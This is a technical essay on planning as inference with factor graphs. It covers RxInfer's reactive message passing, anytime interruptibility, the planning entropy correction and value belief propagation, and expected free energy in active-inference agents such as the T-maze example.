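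By September 2026 RxInfer had reached version 5.5.2, and a small group was still actively developing it. Ecosyste.ms' *RxInfer.jl* page lists 100 code changes by twelve people in the preceding year, and attributes 992 of the 1,391 changes since the project began to Bagaev. In *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, De Vries (2026) calls RxInfer the most mature open-source platform of its kind, but says that it lacks the robustness, documentation and support that engineers expect from production tools. In 2023 he wrote that it processed data very fast but could not yet be guaranteed to meet hard deadlines.

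Some of the people behind this work have a commercial interest in it. In May 2023, according to The Org's *Bert de Vries* profile, De Vries co-founded Lazy Dynamics, which develops tools for real-time Bayesian agents. Albert Podusenko, the second-largest contributor to RxInfer's code, is its chief executive. Nuijten, who maintains RxInfer with Bagaev, lists the company as an affiliation on the 2026 planning paper. De Vries also works part-time for GN Hearing, a hearing-aid manufacturer that partly funded the 2023 paper. That paper, which the journal accepted in April 2023, shortly before the company's founding, declares no conflicts of interest. These ties are a reason to want tests by other groups, though they don't invalidate the benchmarks, whose code and data are public.

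### An agent with no planning procedure

De Vries argued in 2023 that an agent should contain no hand-written planning procedure. His example is Sarah, a competent engineer but not an expert in inference, who has to build a four-legged robot that enters a building and closes a valve. In the usual style, she would write a loop that collects an observation, updates the state, lists candidate plans, predicts the outcome of each, scores them and picks the best. In the reactive style, she would specify the model and add one instruction, to react whenever free energy can be reduced.

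Besides saving Sarah work, he says, this avoids decisions that nobody can get right in advance. For example, how far ahead the robot should plan depends on its situation. A written procedure fixes this horizon before deployment, while a reactive agent would infer it as it goes. A procedure tied to one model also stops working when the model's structure changes.

The argument is convincing about the order of calculations but less so about the horizon. A graph with twenty future steps has a horizon of twenty, regardless of the order in which messages are passed. To change the horizon, the agent would have to add or remove parts of its graph while running, which de Vries described as an ongoing research issue. The designer also still chooses the message rules, which determine whether the planner is optimistic about random outcomes.

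Some control flow also remained in practice. To get twenty iterations per observation in the hierarchical filter, Bagaev and de Vries used an ordinary loop that feeds the same observation to the graph twenty times, so that the nodes react again.

### What makes an algorithm "anytime"

De Vries's case for using reactive message passing in robots relies heavily on interruptibility. In 2026 he wrote that an agent can stop the process at any time and act on the best beliefs it has so far. Computer scientists have studied this property since the 1980s, when Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithm" for planners whose available time isn't known in advance.

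An anytime algorithm must have an answer ready at every moment, and the answer should improve with time. Its performance profile plots the expected quality of the answer against time. Shlomo Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) lists several other useful properties: quality should never fall as time passes, the largest gains should come early, and the program should be able to compute the quality of its current answer. Kok and Vlassis's anytime max-plus depended on this last property.

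Zilberstein also distinguishes interruptible algorithms from contract algorithms, which must be given their time limit at the start and may return no useful result if stopped sooner.

### A goal twenty steps away

Suppose a robot stands at a fork, with a charger twenty steps away at the end of the left corridor. The goal factor is attached to x₂₀ and is zero everywhere except at the charger. Left and right have equal priors, and all messages start as constants. In each round, all twenty transition factors send new messages at the same time, each along its three edges.

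| Rounds completed | Earliest action the goal has affected | Belief that the robot should go left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | u₂₀ | 0.5 |
| 10 | u₁₁ | 0.5 |
| 19 | u₂ | 0.5 |
| 20 | u₁ | 1 |

A robot that has to move after nineteen rounds does no better than choosing at random. The planner always has a valid answer, but its performance profile is flat for the first 95% of the planning time and then jumps, so the answer is useful only near the end.

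The parallel rounds are also wasteful, since only 20 of their 1,200 messages carry the goal's influence to the first action. A backward sweep from the goal sends just those 20, but it needs a prescribed order. Stopping it after 19 messages still leaves the belief at 0.5.

Reactive message passing avoids unnecessary calculations, as the sweep does, but doesn't need a prescribed order. When the goal factor appears, the last transition factor sends a message that triggers the one before it, and so on back to the fork. This is an advantage over updating everything in rounds, but the first action still has to wait for a chain of 20 calculations.

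The advantage depends on when nodes react. Suppose each of the 20 future states has its own goal factor, and the factors arrive one at a time. If nodes react to any change, each new factor sets off a chain of messages back to the fork, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages. If each node waits for all its inputs, 20 messages are enough, but one missing input blocks every message that depends on it. An engineer who wants the system to keep working when a sensor fails therefore has to accept some of the extra messages.

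A robot that is already on its way can reuse the messages from its previous plan, so stopping early returns that plan instead of the prior. This helps if little has changed. But if someone has moved the charger to the right-hand corridor, the robot will remain certain that it should go left until updated messages have passed all the way back to its first action. Until then, nothing in its belief about that action shows that the belief is out of date.

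A planner can get useful answers earlier by running complete sweeps with horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps. The sixth sweep includes the charger, and the six together take 63 messages. If the last state in each sweep has a rough estimate of the remaining distance, even the short sweeps give sensible first actions. This is a standard way to turn a contract algorithm into an interruptible one, but it requires the kind of hand-written loop that de Vries wants to remove.

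### When free energy falls at every update

De Vries's claim that stopping early only trades accuracy for speed assumes that each update brings the beliefs closer to the answer. In 2023 he wrote that messages "individually and independently contribute" to minimising free energy, but whether they do depends on the algorithm.

In its simplest form, variational message passing treats the variables as independent and updates one belief at a time, choosing the best belief given the current values of the others. Free energy therefore never rises, provided that the program computes each update exactly and neighbours take turns. Belief propagation lacks this guarantee, as does expectation propagation, which replaces awkward messages with simpler ones that match their means and variances.

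Turn-taking matters even with two variables. Suppose two robots each choose left or right, and a factor favours matching choices by nine to one. Robot 1 goes left with probability 0.75 and robot 2 with probability 0.25. If robot 1 updates first, its probability moves to 0.25, matching robot 2's, and free energy falls from −1.95 to −2.50. If both update at once, they swap probabilities in every round, and free energy stays at −1.95.

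A perfect swap like this requires perfect timing, but a delay can also do harm. Once both robots are at 0.25, an old message with robot 1 at 0.75 would move robot 2 back to 0.75 and raise free energy to −1.95 again. A program on a laptop can avoid this by making one calculation at a time. Separate machines with slow radio links can't easily avoid it, so the conditions for fully distributed planning also weaken the guarantee behind interruptible planning.

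De Vries (2026) more carefully describes each local update as "designed to reduce" free energy, and acknowledges that behaviour in practice still depends on the graph, the update schedule and the approximations.

Even a guaranteed fall in free energy would not be enough for a planner, because free energy is a total over the whole graph. It can fall when beliefs about step 18 improve, even if the belief about the first action stays at its prior.

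### Measured quality against time

The 2023 paper plots the Bethe free energy over ten iterations of variational message passing, for the hidden Markov model and the hierarchical filter. Researchers on anytime algorithms call for curves like these, but with seconds instead of iterations. In both cases the free energy settles within several iterations. Run time was roughly proportional to the number of iterations, so the curves would look much the same against time. For the hierarchical filter, one iteration took about 0.02 milliseconds per observation on average. A guarantee for hard deadlines would need the longest time as well as the average.

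Turing's sampler is a more conventional anytime method, with the usual trade-off between running time and accuracy. On 300 two-dimensional observations from the linear Gaussian model, its average squared error was 26.5 after 16 seconds and 10.5 after 36 seconds. Message passing is exact on this model and reached an error of 3.3 in 0.033 seconds, so fast that being able to interrupt it matters little.

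These results are encouraging for tracking and filtering, where a new observation mostly affects nearby beliefs in the graph. They provide little evidence about planning, where the most important information may come from the far end. De Vries reports no benchmarks in the 2026 paper and concedes that the engineering case for his approach "remains largely unvalidated". He writes that small experiments have demonstrated anytime inference, but that nobody has yet stress-tested it in large real-time deployments. Later work on robot arms bounds the effect of stopping early when messages are Gaussian.

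### Parallel hardware

Since every node follows the same few rules, de Vries suggests building chips from identical message-passing elements, wired together like the factor graph, with no scheduler. The closest existing test used a graph processor, a chip with many small cores that each have their own memory. In *Bundle Adjustment on a Graph Processor* (2020), Ortiz, Pupilli, Leutenegger and Davison ran Gaussian belief propagation on the 1,216 cores of a Graphcore chip to work out camera positions and the locations of points in a scene from a set of images. With 125 images and 1,919 points, the chip took less than 40 milliseconds. Ceres, a widely used solver, took 1,450 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

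This is strong evidence that message passing suits parallel hardware, but weaker evidence that it works without a schedule, because the chip's cores compute, wait for each other and then exchange data. The problem also suits message passing well, since the graph connects each point directly to the cameras that see it, and much of the relevant information is only an edge or two away.

Clusters of ordinary computers can handle larger models. *AMIDST* (2017), a Java toolbox, includes a distributed form of variational message passing that its developers used on financial data in a model with more than a billion nodes. It runs on Apache Flink or Spark, both of which rely on a central coordinator.

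Each of the 20 messages for the robot at the fork depends on the one before, so more cores would not help. A planner could shorten the wait by merging neighbouring transition factors in pairs, then merging the results, and so on. Twenty factors become 10, 5, 3, 2 and then 1, so five parallel rounds are enough. But a merged factor links states many steps apart, so it needs a table with an entry for every pair of states, while an ordinary message needs one entry per state. For a robot with a million possible states, the table would have a trillion entries. The planner also has to follow a fixed order of merging.

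## Which kind of inference is planning, 2024

A planner that solves the wrong inference problem can choose badly, whatever order it passes its messages in. By 2024, papers on planning as inference had used marginal, MAP or marginal MAP inference. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that none of the three is exact when actions have random outcomes. Planning needs a fourth kind of inference, which differs from the others only in an entropy term.

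### Two small problems

Suppose a robot first goes left or right and then presses one of two buttons. On the left, one button works with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. On the right, both work with probability 0.6. The robot should go left and press the better button. As in the earlier two-room problem, marginal inference with a uniform prior on actions averages over the buttons. This gives 0.5 for left and 0.6 for right, so it favours right.

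In a second problem, the robot sees the result of a coin toss and then has to name it. A policy of naming what it sees always succeeds, while any fixed plan, such as "say heads", succeeds half the time.

If the goal factor is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the four kinds of inference give these problems the following values:

| Inference | What it computes | Buttons | Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Average success over all plans | 0.55 | 0.5 |
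| MAP | Probability of the likeliest successful trajectory | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Marginal MAP | Success of the best fixed plan | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Planning | Success of the best policy | 0.9 | 1 |

After the coin lands, all four methods correctly identify which side is up. Before the toss, however, the first three assign the problem too low a value and would rank a task that succeeds 60% of the time above it, as in the earlier example of comparing plans.

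Another weakness of MAP is that it scores each trajectory separately. Suppose one action always succeeds, in one of ten equally likely ways, and another succeeds 20% of the time, always in the same way. MAP selects the second action because its successful trajectory has probability 0.2, while each of the first action's has probability 0.1.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues classify Attias's planner as MAP inference. They consider Toussaint and Storkey's method exact, but closer to learning than to inference, because expectation maximisation changes the graph's parameters.

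### One objective, four entropies

Minimising the variational free energy is the same as maximising

```
E[ log f(x, u) ] + H(x, u)
```

where q supplies both the expectation and the entropy H. Here f is the product of the start factor, the transition factors and the exponentiated rewards, with every reward multiplied by a positive number β. It contains no prior on actions. The first term is the same for every kind of inference, and only the entropy changes:

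```
marginal:       H(x₀) + Σ  H(xₜ, uₜ | xₜ₋₁)
                        t

planning:       H(x₀) + Σ  H(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ)
                        t

marginal MAP:   H(x₀) + Σ [ H(xₜ, uₜ | xₜ₋₁) − H(uₜ) ]
                        t

MAP:            0
```

H(a | b) is the average uncertainty about a that remains once b is known. A uniform prior on actions would subtract a constant from the marginal entropy, equal to the logarithm of the number of actions for each step.

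Marginal inference and planning differ by the sum of H(uₜ | xₜ₋₁), the uncertainty about each action given the state. Nuijten and colleagues call this sum the planning correction. Free energy includes entropy with a minus sign, so they add the correction to the free energy.

The button problem shows what the correction does. On the right, marginal inference gives the highest total when belief is split evenly between the buttons, which adds an entropy of log 2 to log 0.6, for a total of log 1.2. On the left, the best split is 0.9 to 0.1, for a total of log 1. Marginal inference counts having two equally good buttons as an advantage in itself. With the correction, the totals are log 0.6 for right and log 0.9 for left.

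Marginal MAP differs from planning by the mutual information between each action and the state before it, which measures how strongly the action depends on the state. Matching a fair coin requires a mutual information of log 2. Subtracting this lowers the value of the coin problem from log 1 to log 0.5, the value a fixed plan achieves.

The proof that the planning entropy gives the best policy is short. Put a policy π into the graph as an extra factor at each step. The objective then gains the term

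```
Σ  E[ log π(uₜ | xₜ₋₁) ]
t
```

For any given q, this term is largest when π is q's conditional distribution, q(uₜ | xₜ₋₁). The term then equals minus the sum of H(uₜ | xₜ₋₁), and subtracting that sum from the marginal entropy gives the planning entropy. After maximising over q, the planner can obtain the optimal policy from q.

The central idea is older than 2024. Liu and Ihler (2012), in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, proved a more general result for influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, chance events and payoffs. They subtract the entropy of each decision given what the decision maker observes at that point. In an MDP, where the decision maker observes the state, this entropy term is the planning correction. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues do not cite that paper. They mainly add the comparison between kinds of inference and an approximation for states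 with many components.

### How the values compare

The best values of the objectives always fall in the same order:

```
MAP                      ⎫
                         ⎬ ≤ marginal MAP ≤ planning ≤ marginal, no prior
marginal, uniform prior  ⎭
```

MAP cannot exceed marginal MAP, because it takes only the largest term of a sum of non-negative terms and marginal MAP takes the whole sum. The average value over plans cannot exceed the value of the best plan. Every fixed plan is also a policy that ignores the state, so the best policy is at least as good as the best fixed plan. A deterministic policy's value includes only the trajectories that follow the policy, so it cannot exceed the result of marginal inference without a prior, which adds up all trajectories.

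The order doesn't always hold between MAP and marginal MAP when both are evaluated at the same q, although Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues state that it does for every objective. If a coin toss decides two later actions and nothing else is random, the marginal MAP entropy is log 2 − 2 log 2, which is below MAP's entropy of zero. The order of the best values doesn't depend on this claim.

When the starting state is known and the dynamics are deterministic, observing the state during execution adds no information, so planning and marginal MAP have the same value. Each plan also produces only one trajectory, so MAP has that value too.

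Marginal inference can still go wrong in this case. If the left-hand buttons give rewards of 10 and 0 and the right-hand buttons both give 9.5, it assigns more probability to going right, because 2e^9.5 is greater than e^10 + e^0. But when goals are all-or-nothing and there is no randomness, it gives positive probability only to actions after which the robot can still succeed. This helps explain why so many kinds of inference seemed to work, since many test problems are nearly deterministic.

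### Why the best fixed plan is harder to find than the best policy

Marginal MAP is the closest of the standard methods to planning, but it is also the hardest to compute. Liu and Ihler (2013), in *Variational Algorithms for Marginal MAP*, explain that it can be NP-hard even on a tree, where marginal and MAP inference are easy. The reason is that sums and maxima do not commute. In the coin problem,

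```
max  Σ  p(x) · match(x, u)  =  0.5
 u   x

 Σ  max  p(x) · match(x, u)  =  1
 x   u
```

The first line is the best fixed plan and the second is the best policy.

To find the best fixed plan, a program must sum out all the states before it maximises over any action. Summing out x₁ creates a factor that joins u₁ and u₂, summing out x₂ brings in u₃, and so on. With four actions and twenty steps, the final factor has about a trillion entries, one for each plan. To find the best policy, the program can alternate between summing and maximising, working back from the last step, so no factor has to cover more than one step.

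There is little reason to look for the best fixed plan in an ordinary MDP, since the best policy is at least as good and can be found in polynomial time. When the state has many components, finding the best policy exactly is intractable too, and Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues consider marginal MAP more reasonable in that case.

Liu and Ihler's exact objective for marginal MAP is concave, so it has no false peaks, but it contains the joint entropy of all the actions, which may be intractable to calculate. The version above approximates this objective by replacing the joint entropy with a separate entropy for each action. These are easy to calculate, but the objective is no longer concave, so a search can get stuck on a false peak.

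### The correction does not remove optimism about chance

The planning correction fixes how a planner evaluates its own later choices. It does not by itself stop the planner from expecting good luck, the problem that Levine identified. The value that planning inference maximises is

```
(1/β) log E[ exp(β × total reward) ]
```

In the earlier choice between a sure reward of 1 and a 30% chance of 3, planning inference with β = 1 still ranks the gamble higher, at a value of 1.91. As β approaches zero, each option's value approaches its expected reward, which is 0.9 for the gamble.

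Rearranging the objective shows why. It equals the expected reward under q, minus 1/β times the KL divergence from q's start and transitions to the true ones. When β is large, the penalty for making good outcomes more likely than they really are is small. As β approaches zero, the penalty for any departure from the true dynamics becomes infinite. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues show that the problem then becomes a textbook linear program for solving MDPs.

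Ordinary inference cannot use a small β in this way, because it would treat later actions as nearly random. Planning inference always assumes the best later action, so it avoids this side effect.

Nuijten and colleagues say the correction turns free energy minimisation into maximising expected reward. That is right if q must use the true transition probabilities. If q can use different ones, the result is the exponential value above, and the planner takes the gamble when rewards are at their original scale.

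### Value belief propagation

Suppose now that the state has many components, such as the condition of each machine in a network. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues approximate the planning objective with local beliefs and Bethe entropies, as loopy belief propagation does for the ordinary one. Write xₜⁱ for component i at step t, and paᵢ for its parents, the few components of the previous state that affect it. The planning entropy becomes

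```
Σ H(x₀ⁱ)  +  Σ [ Σ H(xₜⁱ | paᵢ, uₜ)  −  Σ I(paᵢ) ]
i            t   i                       i
```

I(paᵢ) is the mutual information among the parents. It corrects for the components leaving one step as separate variables but entering the next as a group. The last sum also includes the groups of components that determine each reward.

The algorithm infers a good next action for the current state, and runs again after the robot has acted. It doesn't represent the policy as a factor, because that factor would need an entry for every joint state.

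Setting the derivatives to zero gives message rules, as it did for the Bethe free energy. With the exact planning entropy these rules become singular, so the algorithm mixes in a fraction ε of the marginal entropy. The main change from loopy belief propagation is in the messages that go back from a transition factor to its parents:

```
Qᵢ(pa, u) =  Σ  p(x' | pa, u) m(x')
             x'

m(pa)     = [ Σ ( Qᵢ(pa, u) · nᵢ(u) )^(1/ε) ]^ε
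              u
```

Here x' is the next value of component i, and nᵢ(u) is the product of the messages about action u from the other components' factors. The update needs nᵢ(u) because a single action has to suit all the components. Forward messages estimate which states the planner is likely to visit, and the messages about actions give those states more weight.

With ε = 1, the second rule is the ordinary sum over actions. As ε approaches zero, it becomes a maximum. In the button problem, the messages for the two sides are:

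| ε | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The preferred direction changes at an ε of about 0.6. This smoothing has the same effect as Levine's entropy bonus, with a temperature of ε/β.

### The ordinary MDP as a special case

If the state is a single variable, no other components send messages about the action, and ε can go all the way to zero. The backward rule is then

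```
m(x) = exp(β R(x)) · max  Σ  p(x' | x, u) m(x')
                      u   x'
```

The planner sums over next states, as in sum-product, and maximises over actions, as in dynamic programming. To see what this computes, write m(x) = exp(β V(x)). When β is small, exp(βV) is close to 1 + βV, and the rule reduces to

```
V(x) = R(x) + max  Σ  p(x' | x, u) V(x')
               u   x'
```

This is value iteration, the standard dynamic programming method for MDPs, which explains the name value belief propagation. A single backward pass finds the optimal policy, and a forward pass gives the probability of each state under that policy. On an ordinary MDP, treating planning as message passing therefore doesn't produce a better plan than value iteration.

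Its advantage is in the cost for states with many components. If component i has kᵢ parents, reward term j depends on kⱼ components, each component has Nₓ values and there are Nᵤ actions, one iteration over T steps takes on the order of

```
T · ( Σ Nᵤ · Nₓ^(kᵢ + 1)  +  Σ Nₓ^kⱼ )
      i                      j
```

operations. With ten components of ten values, two parents each and four actions, the transition factors need about 40,000 operations per step, far fewer than the 10²⁰ entries per action in the joint transition table. Guestrin and colleagues' linear program also avoids that table, but its cost depends on the order of elimination and can grow much faster than the number of parents suggests.

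The formula gives the computation required for one iteration, but not the number of iterations the planner needs. Like other message-passing methods, this one scales only when the factors are small.

### Tests on random problems

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small MDPs with binary components, two actions and four time steps. Each component had two parents, and the only reward was for getting one component into the right state at the end. They controlled how random the transitions were, on a scale from 0 (deterministic) to 1 (the next state is pure chance). Because the problems were small, the researchers could compute all four kinds of inference exactly. They compared these with value belief propagation on the error in the estimated value and the quality of the next action.

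In highly random problems, value belief propagation did better than exact marginal, MAP and marginal MAP inference on both measures. In nearly deterministic problems, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, as the theory predicts, because they exactly solve a problem close to the planning problem, which value belief propagation solves only approximately.

This is good evidence that the kind of inference can matter more than how accurately it is computed. It is weaker evidence about scaling, since exact methods are unavailable on large problems and loopy message passing may perform worse over longer horizons.

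They also tested a simpler approximation that leaves out the mutual information terms. Its objective is concave, so a standard solver can find the global maximum, which is never below the true value. On highly random problems, this approximation beat exact marginal MAP but not value belief propagation.

### A task that rewards reacting

The second test shows how a planner that considers only fixed plans can fail even if it replans at every step. A robot occupies one of six positions and scores only if it is at the goal position when the task ends. It can turn a dial with settings from 0 to 5. At setting 5, the robot's moves are fully reliable, but the right move depends on where it is. At setting 0, any move from a non-goal position takes it to the goal. The reward for ending at the goal is 1 if the dial is still at 5 and 0.33 otherwise.

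The robot starts at the goal with the dial at 5, and its first action sends it to a random position. A good policy is to leave the dial alone, wait, and use the last action to jump to the goal from wherever the robot is. Value belief propagation does this and scores 1.

A planner based on marginal MAP does not assume it will see its position before the last move. A fixed plan that left the dial at 5 would have to guess that move, and would succeed less than a third of the time. The planner therefore uses its first five actions to turn the dial down to 0, then collects a guaranteed reward of 0.33. Replanning doesn't help, because the planner has already given up the larger reward by the time it sees its position. A perfect MAP planner averages about 0.13.

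Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues designed this task to expose the weakness, and they note that adding positions and steps can make the gap arbitrarily large. The task shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

### Forward and backward planners

The third test used planners from an established line of work. One of them, ARollout, scores each possible first action by passing messages forward while treating all later actions as random. Cui, Keller and Khardon note in *Stochastic Planning with Lifted Symbolic Trajectory Optimization* that this is enough when a random policy's performance indicates how good a state is. That condition does not hold in the button problem, so ARollout would go right.

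Their own planner, SOGBOFA, is the forward planner that Wu and Khardon tested. It looks for a good sequence of later actions, and was a runner-up in the 2018 international planning competition. Cui, Marinescu and Khardon (2018) showed that it amounts to a specialised inference algorithm. The version that optimises a whole sequence approximates marginal MAP. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference*, a 2017 chapter, had already equated finding the best fixed plan with marginal MAP, and warned that such plans are not optimal when outcomes are random.

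With exact inference and a uniform prior, forward and backward planning agree about whole plans because, by Bayes' rule, the plan most likely to succeed is also the most probable plan given success. But the backward planner computes a separate belief for each action, and its belief about the first action averages over the later ones. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues therefore treat forward planning as marginal MAP and backward planning as marginal inference. This difference, rather than more accurate messages, may explain some of the advantage that Wu and Khardon found for forward planning.

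Wu and Khardon also tested mean-field inference, which treats all variables as independent. Here the direction made no significant difference, and the results were poor in some domains. Most of the improvement in free energy came from adjusting beliefs about states, which did little to improve the actions. Freezing every state belief at 0.5 made the planner do better in two domains.

They then developed collapsed state variational inference, which keeps beliefs only about actions and estimates everything else by simulation. It performed about as well as SOGBOFA, but each update of an action variable needed 1,000 simulated trajectories for every possible value of that variable.

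### Six competition domains

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared value belief propagation with ARollout, SOGBOFA and both backward variational methods on six domains from the 2011 planning competition. Each domain has ten problems of increasing difficulty, and each run lasts 40 steps. They tested every planner with lookaheads of four and nine steps and reported whichever gave the higher average over 30 runs.

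In the four nearly deterministic domains, with randomness below 0.05 on the scale above, value belief propagation was competitive with the best of the other planners. It had a significant advantage over SOGBOFA in the other two, Game of Life (0.18) and SysAdmin (0.23). In Elevators, where ARollout did noticeably worse than the others, value belief propagation matched or beat SOGBOFA on most problems. The concave approximation did well overall, though not quite as well as value belief propagation.

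The pattern fits the theory, and these problems are much larger than the synthetic ones. But only two domains have much randomness, and neither is as random as the synthetic problems where value belief propagation had its clearest lead.

The comparison also does not account for computation time. Value belief propagation ran for up to 150,000 iterations before each action, and SOGBOFA for up to 500 gradient updates. These are different operations, so the counts do not show which planner was faster, which would matter for use on a robot.

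The runs used a small β of 0.3, with rewards scaled to a range of 1, because setting β to zero often prevented convergence. With β at 0.3, the planner would only just refuse the earlier gamble, valuing it at 0.3327 against 0.3333 for the sure reward.

### What remains unsolved

Value belief propagation is not guaranteed to converge. If it does, it reaches a fixed point of the approximate objective, which may not be the best one. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues saw better solutions when the messages converged. To help convergence, they used damping and gradually lowered ε from 1 to 0.01 during each run.

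That schedule makes the method harder to interrupt. In the competition runs, ε stayed at 1 for the first 300 iterations, so a planner stopped during that time would have been doing marginal inference. On the button problem, it would have gone right. The paper does not measure how the quality of the action changed with running time.

The algorithm also falls short of fully distributed planning because each step has a single action variable, which connects to the transition factors of all the components. Even if each component had its own processor, every processor would have to exchange messages with that variable. The order of messages also affected convergence. The algorithm used alternating forward and backward sweeps, with an inner loop that settled each time step before moving on.

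A team of robots needs a separate action variable for each robot, and may also need separate observations. The 2012 result of Liu and Ihler covers this case, but the objective can have several local optima. Suppose two robots that cannot communicate each choose 0 or 1. They earn 1 if both choose 1, 0.5 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing 0 is a local optimum, because neither robot gains by changing alone.

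Liu and Ihler tested message passing on networks of sensors that could send each other one-bit signals. With nine sensors, all their methods found better joint policies than the usual approach of improving one policy at a time. A program designed these policies in advance, so the sensors did not compute them themselves.

The 2024 framework assumes that the planner observes the state and knows the dynamics, so exploration has no benefit. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) keeps the planning correction in an objective with unknown parameters.

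## Adding the value of information to the graph, 2015–2025

Gathering information is useful when the planner cannot see everything that matters. Suppose a robot stands at the junction of a T-shaped maze. One arm gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. The better arm is equally likely to be the left or the right, and a sign in a side passage shows which it is. The robot has two moves and cannot leave an arm once it is inside. It should read the sign first and then enter the arm the sign indicates.

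In 2015, the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues used this task, the T-maze, to demonstrate a new score for plans, the expected free energy. The score is part of active inference, a theory in which perception and action both minimise free energy. Most later attempts to make factor-graph planners seek information start from this score.

### Risk, ambiguity and novelty

Expected free energy is a cost, so the best plan has the lowest value. In the 2026 paper by Nuijten and colleagues, the cost of a plan u is

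```
G(u) =   KL[ q(x|u) ‖ p̂(x) ]               risk
       + E[ H[ q(y|x,θ) ] ]                ambiguity
       − E[ KL[ q(θ|y,x) ‖ q(θ|x) ] ]      novelty
```

where x and y stand for all the future states and observations. Risk is the mismatch between the states that the planner predicts under the plan and the states it prefers. Ambiguity is the average noise in the observations, meaning the uncertainty that would remain about y if the planner knew both the state and the parameters. Novelty is how much the planner expects the observations to change its beliefs about θ. It has a minus sign because learning lowers the cost.

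If the goals concern observations instead of states, researchers use a different formula. Leaving out the parameters, it is

```
G′(u) = − E[ log p̂(y) ] − I(x; y)
```

The last term is the mutual information between states and observations, which is how much the planner expects to learn about the state.

Suppose an unknown is equally likely to be left or right, and a sensor reports it correctly 90% of the time. Before the reading, the uncertainty about what the sensor will report is log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the planner knew the truth, the uncertainty would still be 0.33 nats, because the sensor makes mistakes. The reading is therefore worth the difference, 0.37 nats after rounding. This value ranges from zero for a useless sensor to 0.69 for a perfect one. In the T-maze, the sign is worth 0.69 nats, and entering an arm is worth 0.37 because the outcome is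 a 90% reliable clue to where the reward is.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, argue that a reward attached to states cannot reproduce this behaviour, because the value of an observation depends on what the agent already believes. For example, the first look at the sign is worth 0.69 nats and the second is worth nothing. Friston and colleagues also add a term for learning about the model's structure.

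### Scoring plans one at a time

The 2015 method predicts the states that follow from a given plan, computes the expected free energy of each step separately, and adds up the results. The T-maze has four possible moves, so there are 16 two-step plans, and each further step multiplies the number by four.

The method also fails to account for what the robot will have read at the first step when it predicts the second. Visiting the sign twice therefore scores 0.69 nats each time, or 1.39 in total, while visiting the sign and then an arm scores only 1.06. The goal does not change this ranking, because without the sign's information the robot expects to find the reward half the time, and in the usual setup a miss counts against a plan as much as a success counts for it. Van de Laar, Koudahl and colleagues (2022) ran this planner in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, and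 it preferred to visit the sign twice at every setting they report. The robot still gets the reward in many cases, because it plans again after reading the sign.

Friston's group corrected the mistake in 2021 with Sophisticated Inference, which searches a tree of future actions and observations and works out what the agent would believe at each branch. This tree grows even faster than the list of plans. With four actions and two possible observations per step, the number of paths multiplies by eight at every step, reaching about 10¹⁸ after twenty steps. De Vries and colleagues mention a later method that reduces the computation by dynamic programming, but object that it is still a hand-designed planning algorithm.

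### Why plain free energy ignores the sign

Minimising ordinary free energy on a factor graph of the maze fails because a future observation sends no information back into the graph, as the first section showed. Every plan that ends in an arm has a 50% chance of finding the reward, whether or not it passes the sign on the way, so all these plans get the same score.

That score is correct for fixed plans, because they cannot respond to the sign. A policy that goes where the sign points gets the reward 90% of the time. A planner that solved the problem as a POMDP, by searching over policies that depend on beliefs, would therefore visit the sign without any added term. Expected free energy is best seen as a shortcut that avoids this much harder search by rewarding information directly.

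The shortcut also rewards useless information. In one test, van de Laar and colleagues set both arms to give a reward half the time, so knowing the reward's location no longer helped. The planner that used expected free energy still went to read the sign.

### Committing to a definite observation

Van de Laar and colleagues looked for a way to get information-seeking behaviour from standard message passing. They kept the graph and the Bethe free energy but added the constraint that the belief about each future observation must put all its probability on one value, which the algorithm chooses. They reasoned that an agent knows it will observe something, even though it does not know what.

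The algorithm starts with a guess for each observation, updates the beliefs about states, picks the most probable value for each observation, and repeats. If it finds the best values, each plan's score depends on a single sequence of observations instead of the sum over all of them. For the T-maze, with the reward counting only at the second step, this gives:

| Plan | Chance of ending with the reward | Best sequence of observations | Its probability |
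|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, then an arm | 0.5 | Sign points to that arm, then payout | 0.45 |
| Same arm twice | 0.5 | Two payouts | 0.41 |
| Stay, then an arm | 0.5 | Either uninformative signal, then payout | 0.25 |

Plain free energy depends on the second column, so it gives these plans the same score. The constrained version depends on the last column and favors visiting the sign. In the simulations, the constrained planner chose the sign and then an arm. It also earned rewards significantly more often than the 2015 planner over a wide range of payout probabilities and reward sizes.

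However, the constrained planner was more sensitive to how the goals were set up. When the reward also counted at the first step, this planner went straight for an arm and its success rate dropped to 50%. The same change did not affect the 2015 planner.

The constraint probably does not make a planner value information. Van de Laar and colleagues give an example with two levers, neither of which gives a reward. One lever produces either of two outcomes with equal probability, and the other always produces the same outcome. The constrained free energy is 1 bit for the first lever and 0 for the second, so the planner prefers the second, which they call informative. But pulling a lever whose result is certain teaches the agent nothing. The constraint favours predictable observations, and in the T-maze this happens to favour the sign. If the sign also lit up in one of two random colours, the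 probability in the first row would fall to 0.225, and the planner would go straight to an arm.

The method also does not reduce the scaling problem. The planner computed a separate free energy for each of the 16 plans and picked the plan with the lowest value.

### A separate objective for the future

In 2024 van de Laar, Koudahl and de Vries tried a more direct approach in *Realizing Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II*. They used ordinary free energy for the part of the graph that covers the past, and free energy minus a mutual information term for the part that covers the future. Because the algorithm minimises this quantity, it favours plans that provide information. De Vries and colleagues describe the procedure as interruptible and entirely local.

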